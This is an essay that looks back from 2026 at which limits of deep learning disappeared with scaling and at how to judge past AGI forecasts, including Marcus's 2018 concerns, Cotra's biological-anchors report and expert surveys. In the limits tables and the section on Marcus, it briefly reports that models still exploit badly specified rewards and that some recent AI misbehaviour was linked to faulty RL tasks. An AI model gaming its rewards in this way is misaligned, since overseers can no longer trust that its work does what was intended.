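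| Limit | End of 2018 | Late 2026 | Outcome and main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long games with hidden information | OpenAI Five lost to Dota 2 professionals | It beat the world champions in 2019 | Mainly scaling: eight times as much training |
| Judging photographs by texture | A standard network went by shape 22% of the time | A far larger one did so 87% of the time (2023) | Mainly scaling: more weights and images |
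| Working out what "it" refers to | 64% right | About 90% right since 2019 | Mainly scaling: larger language models and more text |
| Reasoning in many steps | Language programs gave short answers after training for each test | Models solve open problems in mathematics | Scaling plus new methods: RL on answers a program can check |
| Practice needed to learn a skill | 83 hours of play for an Atari game | RL on language models starts after pretraining | Bypassed: text supplies much of the knowledge |
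| Rare events on the road | Waymo had a few hundred customers and a driver in each taxi | It gives about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California | Partly bypassed: mapped areas and remote staff |
| Rewards that are hard to specify | Programs exploited badly written rewards | Models still do | Still present |
| Altered versions of a familiar game | Trained programs failed | Programs trained on one game still often fail | Still present |
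| Images altered to fool a network | The best-tested defence got 47% right | The best gets 75% right, and people about 90% | Still present, though reduced |
| Handling objects | Robots emptied bins and turned a block | Robots do some chores in new homes, with mistakes | Still present: physical data is scarce |

Scaling was the main reason for three of the ten changes. That count depends on how the list is divided, and some labels are debatable. For example, OpenAI also adjusted its Dota program many times. The row on altered games applies only to programs trained on a single game. One language model can now do a wide variety of tasks, so poor transfer is no longer a general limit of deep learning.

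### Marcus's ten concerns

The list that Marcus published in January 2018 is a fairer test, because he could not choose the items with hindsight.

| Concern about deep learning | Outcome | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It needs a great deal of data | Bypassed | Pretraining still takes trillions of word fragments, but a trained model can use a new word after one definition |
| What it learns transfers poorly | Scaling plus new methods | One model solved problems in most areas of mathematics |
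| It has no natural way to represent hierarchy | Mainly scaling | A model wrote a 199-page proof, with arguments nested inside larger ones |
| It struggles with open-ended inference | Scaling plus new methods | Models solve famous open problems, but misread some everyday scenes |
| It is hard to see inside | Still present | Researchers cannot read most of a model's workings from its weights |
| It makes little use of prior knowledge | Bypassed | Models learn physics from text instead of starting with Newton's laws |
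| It does not separate cause from correlation | Still present in part | Models can explain why taller children know more words, but programs still learn misleading cues |
| It assumes a stable world | Still present in part | Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones |
| People cannot fully trust its answers | Still present | The best model scored 92% when it had to answer four versions of an easy question consistently |
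| It is hard to engineer with | Still present | One faulty reward can distort a model's behaviour |

The biggest change is in inference. Marcus wrote that no deep learning system could draw open-ended inferences from real-world knowledge with anything like human accuracy. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

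Few of these results came from just searching for a counterexample. In October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and only 21% of the results were counterexamples, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%, typically using about three hours of ordinary computing on each. Some solutions also showed a kind of transfer that deep learning lacked in 2018. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, in "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that had almost nothing in common.

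Still, mathematics differs somewhat from what Marcus described. One of his examples was a reader inferring a character's intentions from indirect dialogue, and a proof checker can't verify that inference. The mathematical results also covered only about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI's model attempted.

Marcus also proposed tests of progress. One was a science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds. Less than two years later, in September 2019, the Allen Institute for AI announced that its Aristo program, which used models such as BERT, had correctly answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions that had no diagrams. A harder test was general game playing, in which learning one game should help with a very different one.

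Most of the remaining concerns are about how well people can understand or rely on a system. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people something to check, but OpenAI found that this text had become somewhat harder to follow in GPT-6 Astra. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), mentions this finding and adds that some recent cases of misbehaviour by AI models were related to faulty RL tasks. Marcus was right that these problems were deep, but they did not prevent large gains in what the systems could do.

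He also deserves some credit for recommending that researchers combine deep learning with programs that manipulate symbols. Language models now write and run code, and use Lean to check proofs. A model that can write a one-line program can copy any binary number, including the odd ones his networks failed to copy in 1997. But the models are still ordinary neural networks, and they learned to use these tools through training.

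### Did the limits dissolve with scale?

The common summary that deep learning's limits "dissolved" with scale leaves out much of what happened after 2023, if scale means the computation used to train one model.

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published measurements that AI companies usually keep secret. According to 机器之心, he wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is at most about 620 times as much as AlphaGo Zero used in 2017, whereas the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in the five years before AlphaGo Zero. Vladimir Nesov points out in *backslashN's Shortform*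 (2026) on LessWrong that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

Comparing models over several years requires a common scale, because a test that is hard for one model may be trivial for its successors. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on one scale by fitting

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of test b. The constant α_b determines how sharply the score rises with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Epoch AI's capability index uses the same approach with different units, and Anthropic has its own version.

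Anthropic's scores for four OpenAI models show how much can change while pretraining stays the same. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before any RL, predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI measured this loss on its own code.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

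OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with RL to reason step by step. Both scored far higher than GPT-4o, though their loss was almost the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to RL. Both models also beat GPT-4.5, a larger model with better pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining.

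The timing also fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best capability score began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. According to a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), another LessWrong thread, OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't until late 2025. The commenter suggests that both companies sped up when they adopted large-scale reasoning training. The data are sparse, and some people credit Anthropic's later gain to AI help with its research.

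Algorithms and computing power seem to have contributed about equally across the industry. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year, so reaching a given capability took a sixth as much computation as a year earlier. Epoch AI estimated that training computation grew fivefold a year. Together these amount to a 30-fold gain a year, and algorithms account for 53% of it on a logarithmic scale (ln 6 / ln 30).

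That split isn't entirely clean. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, one improvement makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Researchers with small computers might have tried it and given up. Companies also need a lot of computing power to test ideas and generate training data, and Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

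Pretraining has also started to improve quickly again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The loss figures do not show how much of this came from computing power and how much from better methods. OpenAI also measured the loss on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden change might be an artefact of the measurement.

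The sceptics were therefore partly right that deep learning needed new ideas. More computing power alone was not enough to get from GPT-2 to the Riemann hypothesis. But the new ideas did not take decades. Systems could already learn rewards from human ratings in 2017, and OpenAI applied this method to a general language assistant in 2022. Large-scale training in reasoning followed in 2024.

The new ideas also added to deep learning instead of replacing it. Marcus noted that in 2017 Geoffrey Hinton was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the standard algorithm for working out how to adjust a network's weights, and thought entirely new methods would probably be necessary. Language models still train with back-propagation. Hinton had worried that it depended on labelled data, but training models to predict text removed most of that dependence without a new learning algorithm.

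### Learning on the job

The best candidate for the main remaining limit is continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after training. A new employee may be slow in the first week and very good after six months, because they remember corrections and pick up how the organisation works. Companies normally fix a language model's weights before release. The model can use the text it is given, but it does not keep what it learned unless someone saves notes for it or trains it again.

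In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that AI's inability to learn on the job as people do matters. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has never touched the instrument. However good the notes were, nobody would learn to play. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work.

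That December, he added a second argument. AI companies were paying for many practice tasks, known as RL environments, to teach models particular skills, such as using a spreadsheet. He argued that this spending would be wasteful if models could soon learn such skills on the job. A year later, Anthropic was still running thousands of these environments, according to 机器之心. That is decent evidence that models do not yet learn new skills as easily as people do, although a company might want practice tasks anyway, just as people who learn well on the job still go to school.

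Models can learn a surprising amount from text given to them after training. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar and word list for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in early 2026 that continual learning might not be a serious obstacle, because a model can take in a million word fragments at once, an amount that would take a person days or weeks to read.

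The mathematical results also show that models can do very difficult work without months of experience on the job. But mathematics suits them unusually well, because the statement of a problem and the published literature contain nearly everything needed to solve it. By contrast, much of what an experienced manager or engineer knows about their workplace is not written down.

AI might also help to find the missing method. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think it plausible that existing pretrained models could become superhuman AI researchers with further training of other kinds (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). If so, the lack of continual learning could be a real but short-lived limit. Companies may also bypass it, for example by often retraining models on records of their work. The limit would then matter mainly in jobs that leave few records, or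 where customers refuse to share them.

### Could an observer in 2018 have sorted the limits?

By the end of 2018, there were three signs that scaling might remove a limit. Performance was already improving steadily with more data or practice, the data was cheap to get in large amounts, and collecting it didn't require physical trials.

| Limit | Steady improvement | Cheap data | No physical trials | Outcome |
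|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long games with hidden information | partly | yes | yes | Mainly scaling |
| Judging photographs by texture | partly | yes | yes | Mainly scaling |
| Working out what "it" refers to | partly | yes | yes | Mainly scaling |
| Reasoning in many steps | no | partly | yes | Scaling plus new methods |
| Practice needed to learn a skill | no | only in simulation | only in simulation | Bypassed |
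| Rare events on the road | no | no | no | Partly bypassed |
| Rewards that are hard to specify | no | no | yes | Still present |
| Altered versions of a familiar game | no | yes | yes | Still present |
| Images altered to fool a network | no | yes | yes | Still present |
| Handling objects | yes | no | no | Still present |

Scaling removed exactly the three limits without a "no". Easily obtained data was not enough by itself. A program can generate as many altered images as anyone wants, but the limit involving them remained. Steady improvement was not enough either. Google's robot arms failed less often as they collected more grasps, but each grasp took time on a real machine.

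This fit is less impressive than it looks, because signs that work are easy to choose once the outcomes are known. The three "partly" entries for steady improvement are also generous. Errors in predicting words and classifying photographs fell smoothly as the data grew, but there was little evidence in 2018 that common sense or attention to shape would improve in the same way. A sceptic could fairly have written "no" for all three, and the signs would then have implied that scaling would remove none of the listed limits.

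The signs are also of little use for predicting what new methods can do. Reasoning and altered images look almost the same in the table, yet models now solve famous open problems while altered images still fool the best networks. Adding a fourth sign, whether a computer can check the answers, would not separate the two. AlphaGo Zero had shown in 2017 how far a program could get by practising against a clear score, but a computer can check the label on an altered image too. An observer could have identified tasks based on text and ordinary images as the most likely to benefit from scaling, but had no comparable way to tell which of the other limits would last.

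The same signs are unfavorable for learning on the job. A single workplace produces little data, and much of it is private, so more computing power alone seems unlikely to be enough. But the signs were also unfavorable for reasoning in 2018, and a new method changed that within six years.

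## Judging the forecasts without hindsight

Anyone who knows in 2026 that language models solve famous open problems will find it hard to imagine doubting in 2018 that they ever would. Psychologists have measured this hindsight bias, and their experiments suggest that trying to ignore the outcome does not help much.

### Hindsight bias

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students short accounts of events they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the account. Others also read an outcome, but Fischhoff gave different groups different outcomes, so most of these were false. All the students then estimated how probable each of four outcomes had been, given the facts in the account.

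Students who had read no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21% and 38%. Across four events, reading an outcome raised the probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important to them. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution only after serious setbacks.

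Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a related study, people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, and later tried to recall their predictions. When they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. A forecast that someone wrote down in 2018 is therefore much better evidence of what that person expected than a later memory of having expected AGI soon.

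These results may be less solid than their fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 people, and two failed ones.

### Outcome bias

Knowing the outcome can also distort judgements of a decision even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a man of 55 with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. Twenty students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, though the doctor had known the same facts in both cases.

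Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count when judging a decision. Seven said no, but the outcome had affected their own ratings. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the same bias.

Another of the 1988 experiments shows that luck can outweigh good reasoning when people judge decisions. Students imagined that a classmate was betting on red for both of them, first with a deck of unknown composition and then with an ordinary one. Switching to the ordinary deck was sensible after a loss, because the black card suggested that the unknown deck held more black cards, but after a win there was a good argument for staying. The classmate switched either way, so the decision was better after a loss. Yet 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate bet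 for them again after a win, compared with 3 of 29 after a loss.

A critic who thinks the success of language models was obvious from Trinh and Le's 64% on Winograd schemas may be showing hindsight bias. It is outcome bias to agree that a 1% forecast fitted the evidence of 2018 but call it foolish because AI then improved quickly.

Outcomes still help in judging a decision when nobody knows what it was based on. Baron and Hershey give the example of a space-shuttle accident, which is a fair reason to suspect bad decisions until an inquiry learns more. Most people who answered the 2016 survey gave dates without reasons, so outcomes are some evidence of how well they reasoned. Outcomes are much weaker evidence about the reasoning of a forecaster such as Baumann, who published his argument.

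### Accuracy, reasoning and action

An old forecast raises three separate questions, which people often confuse: whether it was accurate, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether people acted sensibly on it. Someone who picked 2029 from gut feeling may turn out to be right despite poor reasoning. Careful reasoning that gave an event a 10% chance can still have been sound if the event happens. And people with a good 10% forecast may act badly by treating the chance as zero, since homeowners routinely insure against much smaller risks.

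### How to score a probability

A forecast of 10% is not simply right or wrong, but it can be scored. The logarithmic score is

score = log₂ p

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The best possible score is 0, for complete confidence in the right answer, and the units are bits. Forecasters get the best average score, by their own lights, if they state the probability they really believe.

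Suppose one person gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in a certain period and another gives it 10%. The table also includes the forecasts for 2028 by Anna and Carl, the imaginary forecasters who shared a median of 2058.

| Chance given to AGI in the period | Score if it arrives | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1.32 | −0.74 |
| 15% (Carl) | −2.74 | −0.23 |
| 10% | −3.32 | −0.15 |
| 1% (Anna) | −6.64 | −0.01 |

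If AGI arrives, a forecaster who said 40% scores two bits higher than one who said 10%, because log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2. If it does not, the first forecaster scores 0.58 bits lower, because log₂(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.58. Saying 40% therefore has the higher expected score if the real chance is above about 23%.

Two bits is a small gap, equal to the lead that someone who confidently calls two coin tosses correctly has over someone who says 50% each time. The gap between Anna and Carl is more serious, because Carl would gain 3.9 bits on her if AGI arrived by 2028 and lose only 0.22 if it did not. This shows how much confidence a forecast of 1% requires, though it doesn't show that 15% is right.

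### Why most of the forecasts are still open

Nobody can yet score a forecast with a median of 2058. The forecast gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then, so if AGI arrives in 2030, the score will depend on how much of that probability the forecaster gave to the years around 2030. If AGI has not arrived by 2050, the median may still turn out to be about right.

The deadlines for a few near-term forecasts have already passed. In the 2016 survey, the averaged forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, while the median respondent gave it a 1% chance within ten years. HLMI did not arrive, so the respondents who said 1% score better on this question than the averaged forecast, but by only 0.14 bits. Baumann's ten-year forecast runs until late 2028.

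Even when AGI arrives, that single event will not show whether an accurate forecast came from skill or luck. Shorter-term forecasts help because there are many of them. Grace and colleagues expected their survey's nearer milestones to show how reliable individual experts were.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Levermore (2023) checked the survey's forecasts for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing good Python code. For each task, respondents had named the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. From the median answers, Levermore estimated that the experts had expected about 9 of the tasks to be feasible by February 2023. He judged that AI had publicly achieved 10 by then.

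He then calculated a Brier score, as Brundage had done for his own forecasts, by averaging the squared errors. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the task isn't achieved and 0.81 if it is, so lower is better. The experts scored 0.21. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, and random probabilities would have averaged 0.33.

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every date 1.5 times further away | 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both) |
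| Every date 1.2 times further away | 0.25 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.2 times nearer | 0.24 |
| Every date 1.5 times nearer | 0.29 |

On this evidence, the experts judged the overall pace of progress fairly well but were less good at predicting which areas it would come in. Someone who expected 9 of the 32 tasks to be achieved, and so gave each one a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts. If the experts' forecasts are shuffled among the tasks, the average score over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Levermore tried a single shuffle, which happened to score worse, at 0.31, and he took that result as a sign that the experts knew which areas would move fastest.

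The result is also fragile. Levermore rounded most forecasts down, so a task with a 10% chance after five years and 50% after ten counted as 10%. This made the experts look more pessimistic than they were. Reversing his verdict on one such task would also change the score by 0.025, and two reversals could make it worse than the score for always saying 50%. Some verdicts were close calls. He judged that AI could not yet beat professional testers at all Atari games, although Agent57 had passed the standard human benchmark on all 57 in 2020. He also judged that AI could answer open-ended questions well, a verdict that depends on what "well" means. He acknowledged that his judgements were somewhat subjective and that accuracy over a few years might not carry over to decades.

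Progress had been faster than the experts expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics. Mathematics later moved faster than expected too. The median respondent had given a 10% chance that AI would prove theorems worthy of the top journals within 10 years, and a 50% chance within 50. Ten years after the survey, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude models. By contrast, respondents gave a 50% chance that a robot would fold laundry as well as people within five and a half years, and Levermore found that none had.

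### Experts and forecasters on later benchmarks

Forecasts made after 2020 mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers Karnofsky had consulted in 2016, ran a contest to predict AI scores on tests including MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes his finding that results on tests such as MATH fell in "the far right tail" of the forecasters' ranges. A second contest also produced underestimates. Some of the participants were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

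It is unclear which group did worse. That review describes superforecasters as the furthest off and says machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes experts as further off than forecasters.

Experts also underestimated progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its panel predicted the best score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, but it still did so about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

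Other groups did better. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (40%, against a result of 40.7%). It was too high on one programming test (88% against 81%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). They also expected the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion.

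In that survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than people who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be chance. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, if one thinks the tests leave out most of what matters. Benchmark results can therefore show that a forecaster underestimates measured progress, but they don't settle the dispute about AGI.

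Scores from different sets of questions are also hard to compare. In a tournament run from December 2018 to December 2019, forecasters on the website Metaculus had an average Brier score of 0.146 on the AI questions settled by then, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). The 2016 survey's score was much worse, at 0.21, but predicting AI six years ahead is harder than predicting it a few months ahead.

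### Cotra's 2020 report

The best-documented argument about a long forecast concerns a report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. It came out too late for the 2018 observer, but she set out her reasoning so fully that it is a good case for practising these distinctions. Like Karnofsky in 2016, she forecast "transformative AI" rather than AGI. Her method had three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Cotra used several biological comparisons, or "anchors", from the computation in a human brain to that in all animal brains over the course of evolution.
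2. Estimate how fast the available computation would grow, allowing for cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms.
3. Find the year when the supply would reach the requirement, and average over the different anchors.

*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by Scott Alexander, reports that Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her overall forecast had a median of about 2050 and a 15% chance by 2036.

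In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that anyone could already see that this reasoning was unsound. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers use energy so differently from brains. He thought they also used computation so differently that the biological figures were worthless even as the middle of a wide range. He added that the figures were likely to be too high, because researchers keep finding methods that need less computation. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that, at this rate, 2006 methods should have been able to match any 2021 result with about fifty times as much computing power, which he found absurd.

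He also noted that forecasters tend to put AGI thirty years away, whatever the year, and that Cotra's median was thirty years away too.

In December 2025 Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of promoting badly derived estimates such as Cotra's, and letting them guide its funding, at the expense of better ones. He rejected the defence that such forecasts had given earlier dates a probability of about 10%. He compared this to a passenger in an expensive suit announcing, after the ship has hit an iceberg, that there is a 10% chance it will sink within the week.

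### The replies

Cotra's defenders objected to treating her median as the forecast. One compared it to a life-expectancy table: in 1990 a 52-year-old American woman could expect to live about another thirty years, but nobody would take that as a claim that she would die in 2020. Karnofsky similarly distinguished setting bounds on AI timelines from pinpointing a date in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful.

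Another defender pointed to the probability Cotra gave to the near term. She might have given about 10% to the years from 2025 to 2036, and bolder people at the time perhaps 40%. If AGI arrives in those years, they will have beaten her by the two bits worked out above, a real but not overwhelming advantage. Some of her forecasts also compare well with her contemporaries'. According to one reply, she expected billion-dollar training runs by 2025, while superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million.

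Cotra also changed her mind quickly. By 2022 her median was 2040, and she later moved it to the early 2030s for a somewhat easier milestone. These revisions show that she was paying attention, but not that her original estimate was sound. A forecaster who expects their next revision to go in the same direction as the last should make it now. Two moves in the same direction are weak evidence that she failed to do this, since the second would match the first half the time by chance.

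Shorter forecasts may also prove wrong. Yudkowsky seldom gave probabilities, but he made an even-odds bet, not entirely seriously, that AI would end the world by 2030. Several prominent scenarios have AGI arriving in 2027. If these forecasts fail, Cotra's report may look better. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in spring 2026 still put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

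### Was the error visible in 2020?

By 2026 there was enough data to see where Cotra's model had gone wrong. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander describes John Crox's comparison of her assumptions with measurements from 2020 to 2025. She had been close on spending and chip prices, but algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year, and she had expected about 1.3 times. This and smaller errors led her to expect effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

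Alexander puts the distance to cover at about twelve factors of ten. At constant rates, the time needed is 12 divided by the number of factors of ten gained each year:

| Yearly growth in effective computation | Time needed | Starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 22 years | 2042 |
| 4.6-fold (her main source on algorithms, taken at face value) | 18 years | 2038 |
| 10.7-fold (measured) | 12 years | 2032 |

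These dates are only illustrative. Cotra's model had growth slow down eventually, which is one reason its median was later than 2042.

The middle row helps separate what she could have known from what she could not. Her main source was a single study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers had been working directly on that narrow test, and a broader system might be harder to improve. Using the study's rate would have moved the date only three or four years earlier. Most of the error arose because algorithms for the most advanced systems improved much faster than those for an old image test, and she had no good measurements of that in 2020.

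But she knew this number was shaky, and wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, later pointed out that the model used single values for such rates where it should have used ranges. Wider ranges would have put more probability on early dates and on very late ones. Alexander notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the typical forecast of early 2026. The fairest criticism of the report concerns this near-term probability more than the median.

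Yudkowsky correctly predicted that more efficient methods would arrive faster than Cotra assumed. His more specific expectations have been less accurate. He guessed that GPT's design, scaled up with the training methods of the time, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, and he expected new kinds of methods to overtake it. Companies have since added large-scale RL, so nobody has tested exactly the case he described, but the leading systems are still large neural networks first trained to predict text. He seems to have been right about the direction of Cotra's error but partly wrong about the reason.

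Open Philanthropy could have acted sensibly even if its median forecast was too late, because a 15% chance of transformative AI within 16 years was high enough to justify urgent work. People familiar with its work replied to Yudkowsky that much of its AI safety funding was aimed at cases where AI came sooner or was more dangerous than the headline estimates implied. If that is right, the late median did less harm than he thought.

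### Finding the people who were right

Once AGI arrives, it will be easy to find someone who predicted the year. The guesses Martin Ford collected in 2018 ranged from 2029 to 2200, so either an early or a late arrival would make someone look right. A correct date alone wouldn't show that the forecaster understood AGI. If 1,000 people each predict ten coin tosses, about one of them will get all ten right by luck.

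Forecasters also look more or less accurate depending on which of their forecasts one picks. In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky criticised Cotra for expecting AGI too late, and recalled that as a teenager he had owned a T-shirt that read "Singularity 2005". Cotra's 2020 median now looks late to many people, but she came third of the 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's survey. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. The next four years will determine whether he seems far-sighted or mistaken.

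A fair comparison requires choosing the forecasters before looking at the results and counting all their forecasts, including the dull and embarrassing ones. It also has to include pessimists whose correct forecasts went unnoticed, since few people write about breakthroughs that did not happen.

### Tests of a reasonable forecast

None of these tests requires knowing when AGI arrives:

- **Record:** Did the forecaster write the forecast down at the time, define what they were predicting and give a probability for the near future as well as a median?
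- **Evidence:** Did they use the public evidence on both sides, including results that were awkward for their view?
- **Weakest step:** Did they identify the assumption they were least sure of, and widen their range to allow for it being wrong?
- **Sensitivity:** Would their method have given a different answer if the evidence had been different, or would it have said "thirty years" in any decade?
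- **Revision:** Did they say what would change their mind, and did they change it when that happened?
- **Action:** Did they prepare for the whole range of dates they considered possible, or only for the median?
- **Reversal:** Would a critic judge the same reasoning equally harshly if events had gone the other way?
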